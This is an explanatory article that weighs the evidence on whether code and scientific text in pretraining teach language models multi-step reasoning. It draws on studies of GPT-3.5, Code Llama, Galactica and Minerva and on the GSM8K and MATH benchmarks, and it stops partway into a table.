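# Do language models need code and scientific text in pretraining to reason in several steps?

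## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, the model works through a huge body of text and predicts the next token at every position. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Developers don't mark up the text with questions and good answers at this stage, so the model learns everything it can do by the end of pretraining from predicting text.

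That text comes from several kinds of source, and the mixture is the share of tokens from each. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Baidu, lists multilingual web crawls, curated collections, books, scientific publications, code repositories and structured knowledge sources, totalling trillions of tokens. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (Matarazzo and Torlone, 2025) divides such sources into general data (web pages, books, conversation) and specialised data (scientific literature and code). Training on code teaches a model to write programs, but some researchers suspect that code and scientific text also give models their ability to reason in several steps on any subject.

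Developers can also add data later. Many end pretraining with midtraining, a phase with more high-quality or specialised text, though Baidu uses the name for a phase that teaches the model to handle longer passages. Continued pretraining gives a finished pretrained model more next-token training, usually on a narrower mixture of data. Post-training covers everything after that, namely training on example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. A model that hasn't had post-training is called a base model.

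### Code, scientific text and reasoning

Code and ordinary text overlap somewhat in training data. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, took their code from public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and their ordinary text from C4, a cleaned crawl of English web pages. They point out that programs contain comments and messages in English, and that web pages contain code the filters missed. Pure code, meaning standalone programs without explanation, is also a different kind of training data from code mixed with prose, such as notebooks, tutorials and question-and-answer pages.

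"Scientific text" is an even looser term. It covers research papers but also, on most accounts, textbooks and mathematics from the web. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a pretraining corpus with over 100,000 exercises from the teaching site Khan Academy, each with a step-by-step solution, and about 5 million script-generated problems. A tiny model with this extra training did about as well on competition problems as a model 130 times its size without it. The corpus is mathematical text, but much of it also consists of worked steps, so the gain alone cannot show whether the subject matter or the worked steps helped. Much of the disagreement about this topic involves the same ambiguity.

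Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate results that depend on one another, as in a word problem or a derivation. Recalling a capital city or doing a single addition does not count. Models usually do better when they write the intermediate results down. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) call the steps a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. In one of their examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model shown a sample question with only its final answer replied 27. When the sample also included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

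Wei and colleagues also tested whether the steps themselves improved accuracy. In one variant, models printed a row of dots as long as the equation the problem called for. In another, they wrote the reasoning after the answer. In both cases accuracy stayed about where it was with no steps. So the order matters, and a model has to write out each result before it can use it in the next step. Views differ on whether models learn this skill from programs, from scientific and mathematical writing, or from worked steps on any subject.

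### Two benchmarks and how to read their scores

Most of the evidence uses two sets of mathematics problems. One is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has 8,500 school word problems written by people, with about 1,000 set aside for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and the solver must find how many each person gets if 16 people share them equally. The steps are 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 each. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give only the final answer, without the steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

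MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, is harder. It has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, and covers seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus. In one short problem, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the task is to count the different pairs he can choose. There are six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows, so the answer is 7. Grading on both benchmarks normally compares only the final answer with the answer key, so lucky guesses count as correct, though they seem to be rare. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct GSM8K answers from one model and found sound reasoning behind all but two.

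The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems in MATH. A three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 of 20 sampled problems, and a student who disliked mathematics solved 8. Extrapolating from those models, the researchers estimated that reaching 40% would take around 10³⁵ parameters, which is far too many to be practical. The forecast proved wrong. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model first passed 90% on GSM8K roughly three years after the benchmark's release, and that OpenAI's o1 was almost perfect on MATH by December 2024.

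The best models now score near the maximum on both tests. In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard built on 500 of the MATH problems, with 96.40%. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models because scores have saturated. An OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters scored 94.20% on it, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 5.2% on MATH in 2021. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) reports 98.8% for both GPT-5 and Grok 4 on a 500-problem version. Vals AI measured the same two models at 96.00% and 96.20%, so a gap of two or three points between papers may come only from the choice of problems, the prompt and the grader.

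*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K and that about 5% of its questions were faulty. Some laboratories had already stopped reporting GSM8K scores, and *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classifies it as a "saturated legacy benchmark". The scores of 10%, 30% or 60% that models from 2022 or 2023 got on either test therefore no longer show what AI can do, but they remain useful for comparing two pretraining mixtures, provided that the two models otherwise had the same training.

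Base models score noticeably lower than finished ones. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* compares three base models, which score 65.7%, 65.9% and 73.9% on MATH with eight sample solutions in the prompt. These are different models from the leaders above, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that pretraining now provides a large part of the ability to solve such problems and later training adds to it.

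Any score on these tests can mislead for two reasons. First, one small error can make the final answer to a long solution wrong. Vals AI gives an example in which a model correctly reduced a trigonometric sum to 3 plus three squares and calculated the squares as about 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031, but added them up to 8 instead of 9, so it answered 11 instead of 12. Second, the problems have been public for years, and Vals AI raises the possibility that models saw them in pretraining. This matters particularly for experiments with mathematical text, because mathematics added from the web may include the test problems and their solutions.

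Percentage points and relative change are also easy to confuse when scores are low. In the results of Hendrycks and colleagues, the smallest GPT-2 model scores 5.4% and the largest 6.9%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points, or 75 more correct answers out of 5,000. Their table lists this gain as +28%, because 1.5 is 28% of 5.4. From a starting score of 90%, the same 1.5 points would be a relative change of less than 2%, so a relative gain means little without the starting score. They also found that training on worked solutions raised accuracy by a relative 10%, which is about half a percentage point at scores this low.

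### Three meanings of "needed"

Read strictly, "models need code to reason" means that a model cannot learn to reason in several steps unless its pretraining includes code, scientific text, or both. A single model that reasons well after training on neither would refute this claim. Confirming it is much harder, because a model that fails without code may have been too small or had too little training of any kind. Also, "without code" usually means "with very little code" in practice, because some code ends up in other categories of text.

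The question can also be about efficiency, meaning whether code and scientific text improve reasoning more than other text does for the same training compute. They may do so even if models can learn to reason in several steps without them. The answer depends on the text used for comparison, since a billion tokens of code could improve reasoning more than a billion tokens of random web pages but less than a billion tokens of solved exercises. It also depends on how much code is already in the mixture, because the first billion tokens may well help more than the hundredth billion.

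The weakest claim is that code and scientific text help, but that something else could produce the same gain, such as worked solutions in plain English or the right post-training. This contradicts the strict claim but is compatible with the efficiency claim. To support it, a researcher has to produce the same gain from a different source, because showing that code produces a gain is not enough. A developer who has every kind of text available will care mostly about efficiency, while someone who wants to know where the ability comes from has to decide between the strict claim and this one.

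### The kinds of test

The easiest method is to compare finished models, some with code in their pretraining and some without. Such a comparison can suggest a hypothesis about the effect of code, but it cannot establish that code caused the difference. Petty and colleagues point out that many developers disclose neither their data nor their training settings, so two models may differ in many ways besides code. Pairs of open models have problems too. Meta made Code Llama by continuing to pretrain its model Llama 2 on code, so Code Llama has had more training in total as well as more code. Comparing the two also cannot show how the effect grows with the amount of code, because it covers only two amounts.

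An ablation removes one source from the mixture, trains a new model and measures what changes. It comes closest to testing the strict claim, especially if the source is removed entirely. But a model trained without one source has usually been trained on fewer tokens overall. Petty and colleagues raise this objection to an ablation by Longpre and colleagues (2024), in which removing code harmed question answering. The harm might have come from the missing code or from the smaller number of tokens. Replacing the removed source with other text addresses this problem and makes the experiment a fixed-budget test.

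In a fixed-budget test the total number of training tokens stays constant, so more code means less of something else. In an additive test the researcher keeps the ordinary text constant and puts code on top, so the total grows. Petty and colleagues, who call the fixed-budget design "competitive", ran both from a starting point of 132 billion tokens of text, and their figures make a convenient example. Let *m* be the share of code. With a fixed budget, code is *m* times the total and text is the rest. In the additive case the text is given, and the total is the text divided by (1 − *m*). For a code share of 25%, the amounts in billions of tokens are:

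| Training run | Ordinary text | Code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 132 | 0 | 132 |
| Fixed-budget test, 25% code | 99 | 33 | 132 |
| Additive test, 25% code | 132 | 44 | 176 |
| Text-only control for the additive test | 176 | 0 | 176 |

For code to be a quarter of the total, the 132 billion tokens of text must be the other three quarters. The total is therefore 176 billion tokens, of which 44 billion are code. Adding only 33 billion tokens of code, a quarter of 132 billion, would make code a fifth of the total.

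The fixed-budget test is the most direct test of the efficiency claim. If the model with 33 billion tokens of code reasons better than the model with none, those tokens helped reasoning more than the 33 billion tokens of web text they replaced, with the same amount of computation. If it does worse on some task, either the added code or the loss of a quarter of its ordinary text could be the cause. At very high shares of code, the loss of text becomes the main explanation. With 90% code, only 13.2 billion tokens of text remain, and the model may struggle to understand the questions, including questions about code. Petty and colleagues add that the design is somewhat artificial, because a developer who wants better programming will normally add code and keep the text.

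In the additive test, both models train on the same 132 billion tokens of text, so a lower score after adding code cannot come from having less text. A higher score, however, may come from training on a third more data of any kind, so the last row of the table adds a control trained on 176 billion tokens of text alone. Comparing this control with the additive run is in effect a fixed-budget test at a larger budget. A paper that reports an additive gain without such a control shows that more data helps but shows little about code.

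Neither design settles the strict claim by itself. The result most relevant to that claim is the no-code model's absolute score, because if that model reasons at all, some reasoning is possible with next to no code. The tests also cannot show whether there are several routes to reasoning unless the researcher tries another ingredient in place of the code. Model size is a further difficulty, since every mixture requires training a new model from scratch, which pushes researchers towards small ones. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that chains of thought helped only models of around 100 billion parameters, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps. Much smaller models reason well today, so that threshold was not fixed. Still, a small experimental model that gains nothing from code may have been unable to use written steps under any mixture.

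## The view that code teaches models to reason

Several later papers trace this view to an essay that Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) wrote at the Allen Institute for AI within two weeks of ChatGPT's release. A copy circulates as *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023). They wanted to know why ChatGPT was so much more capable than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and concluded that multi-step reasoning is "likely to be a magical side product of training on code". *Code to Think, Think to Code* (2025), a survey, makes the stronger claim that models which learn to program also become significantly better at mathematical deduction and logical inference. It counts code as a key factor behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

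### The evidence from GPT-3.5

Fu and colleagues argue by elimination. The original GPT-3 had no training on code and could not solve problems with a chain of thought. OpenAI then produced text-davinci-001 by instruction tuning, which is post-training on example requests and good responses. This model could use chains of thought but scored poorly with them, so instruction tuning seemed unlikely to be the source of the ability. Its successor, code-davinci-002, had trained on both text and code and reasoned far better, which left code as the most likely source. The first version of the essay said that text-davinci-001 could not use chains of thought at all. Denny Zhou, one of the researchers who introduced chain-of-thought prompting, corrected this, so the difference between the two models is one of degree.

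The essay also cites Google's PaLM, which can use chains of thought and had code in its training data (5% in one passage of the essay, 8% in another). OpenAI's code-cushman-001, with only 12 billion parameters, sometimes reasons better than the larger text-davinci-001. Fu and colleagues then compare amounts of data. OpenAI reported only 77,000 examples for instruction tuning, which seems too few to create a new ability, so the tuning may only bring out what the model has already learned. By contrast, the code used to train the first Codex model came to 159 gigabytes, about 28% of the size of GPT-3's training set.

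*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a Stanford comparison of 30 models under the same conditions, also supports this view. On GSM8K, code-davinci-002 scored 52.1% and text-davinci-002 scored 35.0%, while no other model scored above 16%. On synthetic reasoning puzzles in plain English, text-davinci-002 scored 65.1% and code-davinci-002 scored slightly higher. The next best text model, which has 175 billion parameters, scored 29.4%.

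Despite its name, text-davinci-002 was also trained on code, because OpenAI made it by instruction-tuning code-davinci-002, according to Fu and colleagues. The 17-point gap between the two models on GSM8K therefore cannot measure the value of code. If anything, it suggests that this round of instruction tuning reduced the model's accuracy somewhat on problems with worked examples in the prompt. The gap between these two models and all the others supports the hypothesis, but it is really a single case because one model was made from the other. The Stanford results also include an exception, in which the code models scored 0% on two tests of legal reasoning. Random guessing gets about 20% on one of them, so the models probably gave answers in the wrong format.

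The same problem affects a well-known result on everyday planning. Madaan, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners*, gave models a goal, such as serving potpies on a plate, and asked which steps must come before which. They had code-davinci-002 write its answer as a small Python class in which each step is an object that lists the steps after it. They then varied the model and the format separately. The F1 scores below combine the share of predicted links between steps that were correct with the share of correct links that the model found.

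| Model | Answer as plain text | Answer as Python |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 43.1 | 49.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | 44.5 | 56.5 |

The code model led by only 1.4 points with plain text, and most of its advantage appeared when it could answer in Python. Madaan and colleagues treated text-davinci-002 as a natural-language model, but OpenAI had not disclosed its training data, and according to Fu and colleagues it was trained on the same code. The experiment is good evidence that Python suits these models as an output format, but it has little bearing on whether code taught them to reason.

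### What comparisons of finished models leave open

GPT-3 and code-davinci-002 differed in more than their training on code. Fu and colleagues note that GPT-3's web data ended in 2019, while the newer model's data ran to 2021. The newer model could also take in 8,192 tokens at once instead of 2,048. They think OpenAI probably built it on a different base model, which may have been considerably larger. Newer data, a longer context or greater size could each have improved reasoning, and outsiders have no way to separate their effects.

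Fu and colleagues describe their observations as correlations and write that no hard evidence shows code to be the cause. Interconnects' *Code*, a newsletter article that quotes their list, calls the evidence circumstantial. Petty and colleagues, who later ran controlled experiments, classify Fu and colleagues' essay as observational. Fu and colleagues proposed a cleaner comparison of code-cushman-001 with T5 and Flan-T5, since all three models have 11 or 12 billion parameters, but different teams trained them on data that only partly overlapped.

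Comparisons of this kind do not always favor code. *CogBench* (2024), which tests language models with experiments from cognitive psychology, found that, contrary to expectation, fine-tuning on code had no effect on performance. It also had no effect on how far a model uses its understanding of a task's structure instead of repeating whatever was rewarded before. Larger models did better on both measures. The paper calls its analysis preliminary, and the tasks are far from school mathematics, so the result doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it does show that the pattern in the GPT-3.5 family does not automatically extend to other models and other kinds of reasoning.

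### Four ways in which code might help

The hypothesis would be more convincing with an explanation of what a model could learn from programs that it doesn't learn from prose. Its supporters have offered several explanations, which lead to different predictions.

**Long-range dependencies.** In prose, the next word usually depends on the few words before it. In a program it may depend on something hundreds of lines away:

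```
def price_with_tax(net, rate):
    return net * (1 + rate)

# ... 300 lines later ...
total = price_with_tax(80, 0.25)
```

To predict the last line, a model must recover the function's name and the order of its two inputs from the top of the file. Interconnects contrasts this with a story, where a writer can often get by remembering only the last few sentences exactly. Long derivations make similar demands, since the ninth step may use a result from the second. Fu and colleagues credit the idea to a remark by the researcher Peter Liu and leave testing it to future work. One of the Stanford tests comes close to testing it by asking models to supply the missing closing brackets in a string. On that test, code-davinci-002 scored 80.2%, a general model with 530 billion parameters scored 78.4%, and text-davinci-002, which had also trained on code, scored only 59.4%. So training on code did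 not guarantee a good score, and a large general model could nearly match the code model.

**Splitting a task into functions.** Fu and colleagues compare programming in procedures to solving a problem step by step. The GSM8K problem about Beth's cookies, with four batches of two dozen for 16 people, could look like this:

```
def baked(batches, dozens):
    return batches * dozens * 12

def share(cookies, people):
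    return cookies / people

share(baked(4, 2), 16)
```

Each function does one part of the work and passes its result on, and the answer is again 6. But the intermediate result, 96, isn't written in the program, because the computer calculates it when the program runs. Code alone therefore shows a model how to divide up a problem, but not the written intermediate results that a chain of thought depends on. A tutorial or notebook that prints the 96 and explains it would show both.

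**Tracking the state of variables.** A variable can change its value many times, and correct code depends on its value at each point. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, use a function that calculates an average:

```
total = 0
for num in nums:
    total += num
average = total / len(nums)
```

If the numbers are 2, 4 and 9, `total` goes from 0 to 2, then to 6, then to 15, and the average is 5. A word problem about apples bought and eaten has the same structure. The code file also leaves out these values, so a model could often predict the next line from familiar patterns without tracking them.

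Ma and colleagues also describe code as more logical and less ambiguous than ordinary text. In English, "the sum of 3 and 4 times 2" can mean 11 or 14. In Python, `3 + 4 * 2` is always 11 and `(3 + 4) * 2` is always 14. Code therefore gives a model a consistent link between what is written and what follows from it. But mathematical formulas have the same property, so if this is how code helps, formulas should help about as much.

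### Evidence from entity tracking

Only the third of these ideas, tracking changing values, has had a fairly direct test. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, used a puzzle with seven boxes. The model reads what each box contains, then reads between one and twelve changes, such as "Remove the car from Box 0" and "Put the plane into Box 0", and must list the final contents of every box. A model can get an unchanged box right by copying its first description, so Kim and colleagues report accuracy by the number of changes to each box. The task is in plain English and needs no programming.

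The study compared base models with versions that had continued pretraining on code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Meta's Llama 2, its chat version (post-trained, but without extra pretraining on code) and Code Llama. Informed guessing, which picks among objects mentioned together with the box, is correct 17.9% of the time after one change and 11.9% after three.

| Parameters | Changes to the box | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat | Code Llama |
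|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1 | 5.0 | 35.5 | 13.7 |
| 7 billion | 3 | 4.3 | 14.3 | 8.0 |
| 13 billion | 1 | 25.2 | 36.7 | 60.8 |
| 13 billion | 3 | 12.8 | 16.3 | 25.4 |
| 70 billion | 1 | 71.9 | 75.7 | 76.6 |
| 70 billion | 3 | 31.2 | 37.3 | 47.3 |

At the two larger sizes, the code versions score higher on every row. The middle-sized model gains 36 points on boxes that change once. The largest was already good at single changes, and it gains mainly on boxes that change several times, as the hypothesis predicts. DeepSeek's code model also clearly beat its base model, but Google's CodeGemma gained little. The smallest Code Llama does worse than guessing. Ordinary chat training helped far more than code at that size, so code is not the only way to improve on this task, at least for a small model.

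Code Llama was trained on about 500 billion more tokens than Llama 2, and no version of Llama 2 was given the same amount of additional ordinary text. This makes the comparison an additive test without a control, in the terms of the previous section. Llama 2's training data already contained some code, so the comparison is between a little code and a lot of it.

Kim and colleagues also tested mathematics, another highly structured kind of data, and found no consistent gain. A version of Mistral with extra training on 1.8 million solutions to mathematics problems did worse than the original in most cases. Llemma, which is Code Llama with further mathematical training, answered 47.9% of the non-trivial questions correctly at 34 billion parameters, compared with 45.5% for Code Llama. This weakens the suggestion that any extra structured data would have had the same effect as code. But Kim and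 colleagues point out that the Mistral data were about a hundred times smaller than Code Llama's code data, and that the models with more mathematical text had all trained on code first. They did not test whether a comparable amount of mathematics alone would teach a model to track boxes.

### The first dedicated experiment

Ma and colleagues went further and trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model from scratch, with the same architecture as PanGu, a family of mostly Chinese text models. They trained it on about 100 gigabytes of text, similar in source and amount to PanGu's, plus about 50 gigabytes of Python. They compared it with the text-only PanGu models of 2.6 and 13 billion parameters on six tests. On the multiple-choice tests, they inserted each option into a template and counted the option that gave the most probable full text as the model's answer, so the model did not write anything.

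| Test | Text only, 2.6 billion | Text only, 13 billion | Text and code, 2.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (exam questions) | 36.36 | 45.45 | 40.90 |
| JEC-QA (Chinese law exam) | 27.00 | 27.00 | 28.70 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 45.93 | 45.18 | 46.06 |
| E-KAR (analogies) | 32.24 | 35.52 | 36.12 |
| CosQA (does this code answer the question?) | 47.01 | 46.85 | 50.50 |
| MBPP (writing Python, overlap with a model solution) | 0.52 | 1.34 | 5.06 |

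The model trained with code beat the text-only model of the same size on all six tests, and beat a text-only model five times larger on five of them. Ma and colleagues conclude that adding code to pretraining significantly improves general reasoning, and that it may help more than adding parameters. The differences are too small to support such a strong conclusion.

On logic, the score rose from 36.36% to 40.90%. Those figures match 8 and 9 correct answers out of 22, and every other logic score in the paper is also a multiple of 1/22, which suggests that the test had 22 questions and the gain is one question. On ScienceQA the gain is 0.13 points. The gain of 3.88 points on E-KAR rests on more questions, since the scores fit 108 and 121 correct answers out of 335, but luck alone can easily move a score on a test of that size by two or three points in either direction. CosQA has only two possible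 answers, so 50.50% is about what guessing would achieve. The 13-billion-parameter model is also hardly better than the smaller one on most of these tests, which suggests the tests were too hard for models of this kind to be good measures of reasoning.

The comparison also has design problems. The model with code trained on the same text as the small text-only model, or its equivalent, plus half as much data again by file size, for a total of about 42 billion tokens. Some of its advantage may come from the extra training, and the researchers did not train a model on 150 gigabytes of text to check. They gave it a different tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with a vocabulary of about 130,000 entries instead of 40,000. This changes how every sentence is divided, in Chinese as well as in Python. The text-only models came from another team, so differences in the training itself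 may have contributed.

Ma and colleagues also report a chain-of-thought test. Adding reasoning steps to the input raised the text-only model's score on E-KAR from 32.24% to 69.55% and the score of the model with code from 36.12% to 72.84%, so the gap between them narrowed slightly. But the researchers supplied the steps, so the test measures how well a model picks an answer after reading someone else's reasoning.

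They also gave the models instruction tuning, with or without programming examples. After tuning that included such examples, the model pretrained on code scored 24.88 on writing Python, while the text-only model of the same size scored 5.61, so having code in both stages helped with programming. On general reasoning, however, the model pretrained on code did slightly worse than the text-only model after the same tuning. It scored 27.20% against 28.66% on E-KAR, a test of analogies, and 41.90% against 43.44% on ScienceQA. It had therefore lost the advantage on analogies that it showed after pretraining. Ma and colleagues infer that code helps general reasoning more in pretraining than in instruction tuning, but their figures provide little evidence that the benefit of pretraining lasts.

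Adding code also lowered the score on DuReader, a Chinese reading test in which the model must find the answer in a document. The score after pretraining fell from 15.29 to 8.73, measured by overlap with the correct passage. This drop is larger than any gain on tests unrelated to programming, although Ma and colleagues describe adding code as having almost no side effects.

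## Galactica, Minerva and the case for scientific text

If code helps models to reason because it is unambiguous and its later lines depend on earlier ones, mathematical and scientific text should help too. It may help more, because papers and textbooks often explain in words why a step follows. Two models from 2022 supported this view, Google's Minerva, presented in June, and Meta's Galactica, released in November. Both teams trained their models on a great deal of scientific text to make them good at science and mathematics, and reported the scores. They did not set out to compare scientific text with code.

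Meta trained Galactica from scratch on an almost entirely scientific corpus, so its scores can only be compared with those of other developers' models. Google made Minerva by continuing the pretraining of a finished general model on papers and mathematical web pages. Because the same model can be compared before and after this added training, Minerva is better evidence than Galactica, although Galactica is the more extreme case.

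### Galactica's corpus

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) built Galactica as a single model to store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge. They assembled 106 billion tokens from selected sources because they thought the usual approach at the time, training on as much web text as developers could collect, wasted computation on text of little use to science.

| Source | Billions of tokens | Share |
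|---|---|---|
| Research papers and abstracts | 88 | 83.0% |
| Code | 7 | 6.9% |
| Reference material (encyclopedias, textbooks, question-and-answer sites) | 7 | 6.5% |
| Scientific databases (compounds, proteins and so on) | 2 | 2.0% |
| Filtered web crawl | 1 | 1.0% |
| Task prompts | 0.4 | 0.3% |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.2% |

About 40 million of the 48 million papers are included only as abstracts because their full texts are not open access. The largest source is arXiv, a preprint server used mostly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, which supplied 35 billion tokens, a third of the corpus. An archive of biomedical papers supplied another 23 billion, so a large part of the scientific text probably contains little mathematics.

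The code in Galactica's training data came from GitHub repositories that accompany research in fields such as machine learning, physics and statistics. Code made up about the same share of the data as Fu and colleagues gave for PaLM, Google's general model, so Galactica is not a test of whether a model can learn to reason without code.

Some formatting choices may also have mattered for mathematics. The team kept formulas in LaTeX, the markup scientists use to type equations, wherever they could recover it. They also made every digit its own token, so 737 became three tokens, which probably makes arithmetic easier to learn.

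Because the corpus was so small, the Galactica models were trained on it about 4.25 times, for a total of 450 billion tokens. Earlier research had suggested that repeating training data harms a model, but the largest Galactica, with 120 billion parameters, kept getting better at predicting held-out text until the team stopped training at the start of the fifth pass. The team suspects that either careful selection or the nature of scientific text lets a model learn more from each token, but did not test which.

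Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that measure, Galactica used a little over half as much as Chinchilla, a general model from DeepMind with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens.

### The worked steps in Galactica's pretraining

Taylor and colleagues did not expect papers alone to teach a model to write out its reasoning, because people leave out steps they can do in their heads. Someone averaging 43, 29, 51 and 13 may write only 136 ÷ 4 = 34 and skip the additions. Text on the internet therefore lacks many of the intermediate results a model would need. This is a problem for the simple view that scientific text teaches a model to reason, since research papers are written for experts and presumably skip more steps than most texts.

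Their remedy was a pair of special tokens marking the start and end of a passage of working, along with 21,543 worked examples in this format. The GSM8K training set supplied 7,473 of them, 9,314 came from 50 question templates with varying numbers, and 3,835 were Khan Academy problems from the corpus of Hendrycks and colleagues. The team wrote the remaining 921, based on examples from the internet, and considered them the best of the set.

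Some of the worked solutions include code. One example asks for the force needed to lift a 35 mm needle off the surface of water, not counting the needle's weight. The solution rearranges the surface tension formula, includes a short Python program to calculate 0.0728 × 2 × 0.035, and gives the answer as 0.0051 newtons. A computer could run such programs, but the team did not run them in its tests, so the model had to predict their output. Because these examples combine physics, algebra, English and code in one text, nobody could tell which of them had helped.

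The worked examples total about 9 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the corpus. They belong to a 358-million-token set of task prompts that the team made by converting existing datasets into text. Most of the prompts ask about the properties of chemicals, and others are exam questions, summaries or dialogues. Developers normally save such material for post-training, but Taylor and colleagues included it in pretraining so that a model of moderate size would handle common tasks without further work. As a result, Galactica isn't a base model in the usual sense.

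### Galactica's scores

One of the team's two main tests of mathematical reasoning was the mathematics part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. This part has 974 questions in five subjects, from elementary mathematics to formal logic, and guessing would get about 25% right. The table compares direct answers with answers given after marked working.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | After written working |
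|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | 1.3 billion | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Galactica | 6.7 billion | 29.2% | 28.0% |
| Galactica | 30 billion | 29.9% | 37.1% |
| Galactica | 120 billion | 35.8% | 41.3% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 35.7% | not tested |

When the models answered directly, the largest Galactica scored level with Chinchilla, which is smaller and was trained mostly on general text. That is a respectable result, because Galactica used less training compute and only Chinchilla received five sample questions, but it is not evidence that a scientific corpus improves mathematical reasoning. Galactica led by 5.6 points only when it wrote out its working, which it had been trained to do on GSM8K and similar examples. Most of the improvement came in elementary mathematics, the subject closest to GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 38.1% to 54.2%. In abstract algebra, accuracy fell from 33% to 27%.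 Writing out the working also lowered the scores of the two smallest models, as Wei and colleagues had found with chains of thought.

Chinchilla might also have gained from writing out its reasoning, though PaLM's results are discouraging. On 261 validation questions in 16 science and mathematics subjects, PaLM with 540 billion parameters scored 19.1% when it wrote a chain of thought, worse than guessing. Galactica scored 42.4% with its own format. Taylor and colleagues add that both models would have done better on these questions by answering directly.

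The result is much clearer on MATH, the set of competition problems. Galactica solved 20.4% of the problems and PaLM solved 8.8%, with the same kind of prompt containing sample solutions. On a test of 5,000 problems, that is about 580 more correct answers, far too many to be due to chance. Even the 30-billion-parameter Galactica, an eighteenth of PaLM's size, solved 12.7%. The special token was not responsible, because the large Galactica model solved only 16.6% when it used the token without sample solutions. The training on worked examples may still have contributed, since it affected the model regardless of the prompt.

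The team also removed every MMLU question that shared a run of 13 tokens with the corpus, to check whether test questions had leaked into it. Scores hardly changed. They report no such check for MATH.

Galactica, trained on a scientific corpus, averaged 48.7% on 57 mostly non-scientific tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests. The open models OPT and BLOOM, each about 50% larger and trained on general text, scored 43.4% and 42.6%. This suggests that scientific text can teach general skills, but OPT and BLOOM were weak baselines. On mathematical MMLU, both scored barely above chance, and Chinchilla scored much higher with fewer than half as many parameters.

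Galactica's results on the BIG-bench tasks that need several steps were also mixed. It scored higher than OPT on questions about the colours of objects (55.0% to 38.7%) and on logic grid puzzles (39.4% to 31.6%), but lower on working out when events could have happened (21.2% to 28.4%) and on calculating dates (16.8% to 21.1%).

Galactica outperformed Chinchilla in subjects that research papers cover and did worse elsewhere. It scored 43% to Chinchilla's 32% in college mathematics, but 41.2% to 58.8% in high-school statistics and 61.7% to 91.2% in high-school government and politics. Taylor and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the corpus having only a few billion tokens of school-level text. Training on papers evidently taught the model much of their content, but did not improve its school-level reasoning to match.

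### How Google built Minerva

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, continued the pretraining of PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Their new dataset had 38.5 billion tokens, 21 billion from arXiv papers and 17.5 billion from web pages containing mathematics. Google Research's summary of the project, *Minerva*, gives the dataset's size as 118 gigabytes. Each source supplied 47.5% of the text in this further training, and the remaining 5% came from PaLM's original general data, presumably so that the model would keep its ordinary language skills.

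The team collected the LaTeX source of 2 million papers submitted up to February 2021. They cut everything before the first section heading and everything from the references or appendix onward, then put the title and abstract back at the top. They removed papers that were extremely long, had no section headings, or used unusually many tokens for their length, which left about 1.2 million.

The web pages needed more careful processing. Web pages usually store formulas in special markup, which simple cleaning programs delete along with menus and scripts. A sentence such as "the energy is E = mc², where c is the speed of light" can then become "the energy is, where is the speed of light". Lewkowycz and colleagues searched for pages with mathematical markup and wrote a program to extract the formulas as text. It worked for the two formats that about 80% of the pages used, and the team discarded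 the mathematics in the rest. They call the combination of ordinary language and correct formulas the main novelty of the work.

The larger models got less extra training. The smallest trained on 164 billion more tokens, about four passes over the new data, and the middle one on 109 billion, not quite three passes. The largest took so much compute to run that it trained on only 26 billion, less than two thirds of one pass.

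### Before and after

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for PaLM and then for Minerva, with one attempt per question. The undergraduate test has 272 problems from courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, mostly in chemistry, astronomy and differential equations. The last column covers the science, mathematics and engineering subjects of MMLU, where the models chose an answer directly.

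| Parameters | Extra tokens | MATH | GSM8K | Undergraduate problems | MMLU, technical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
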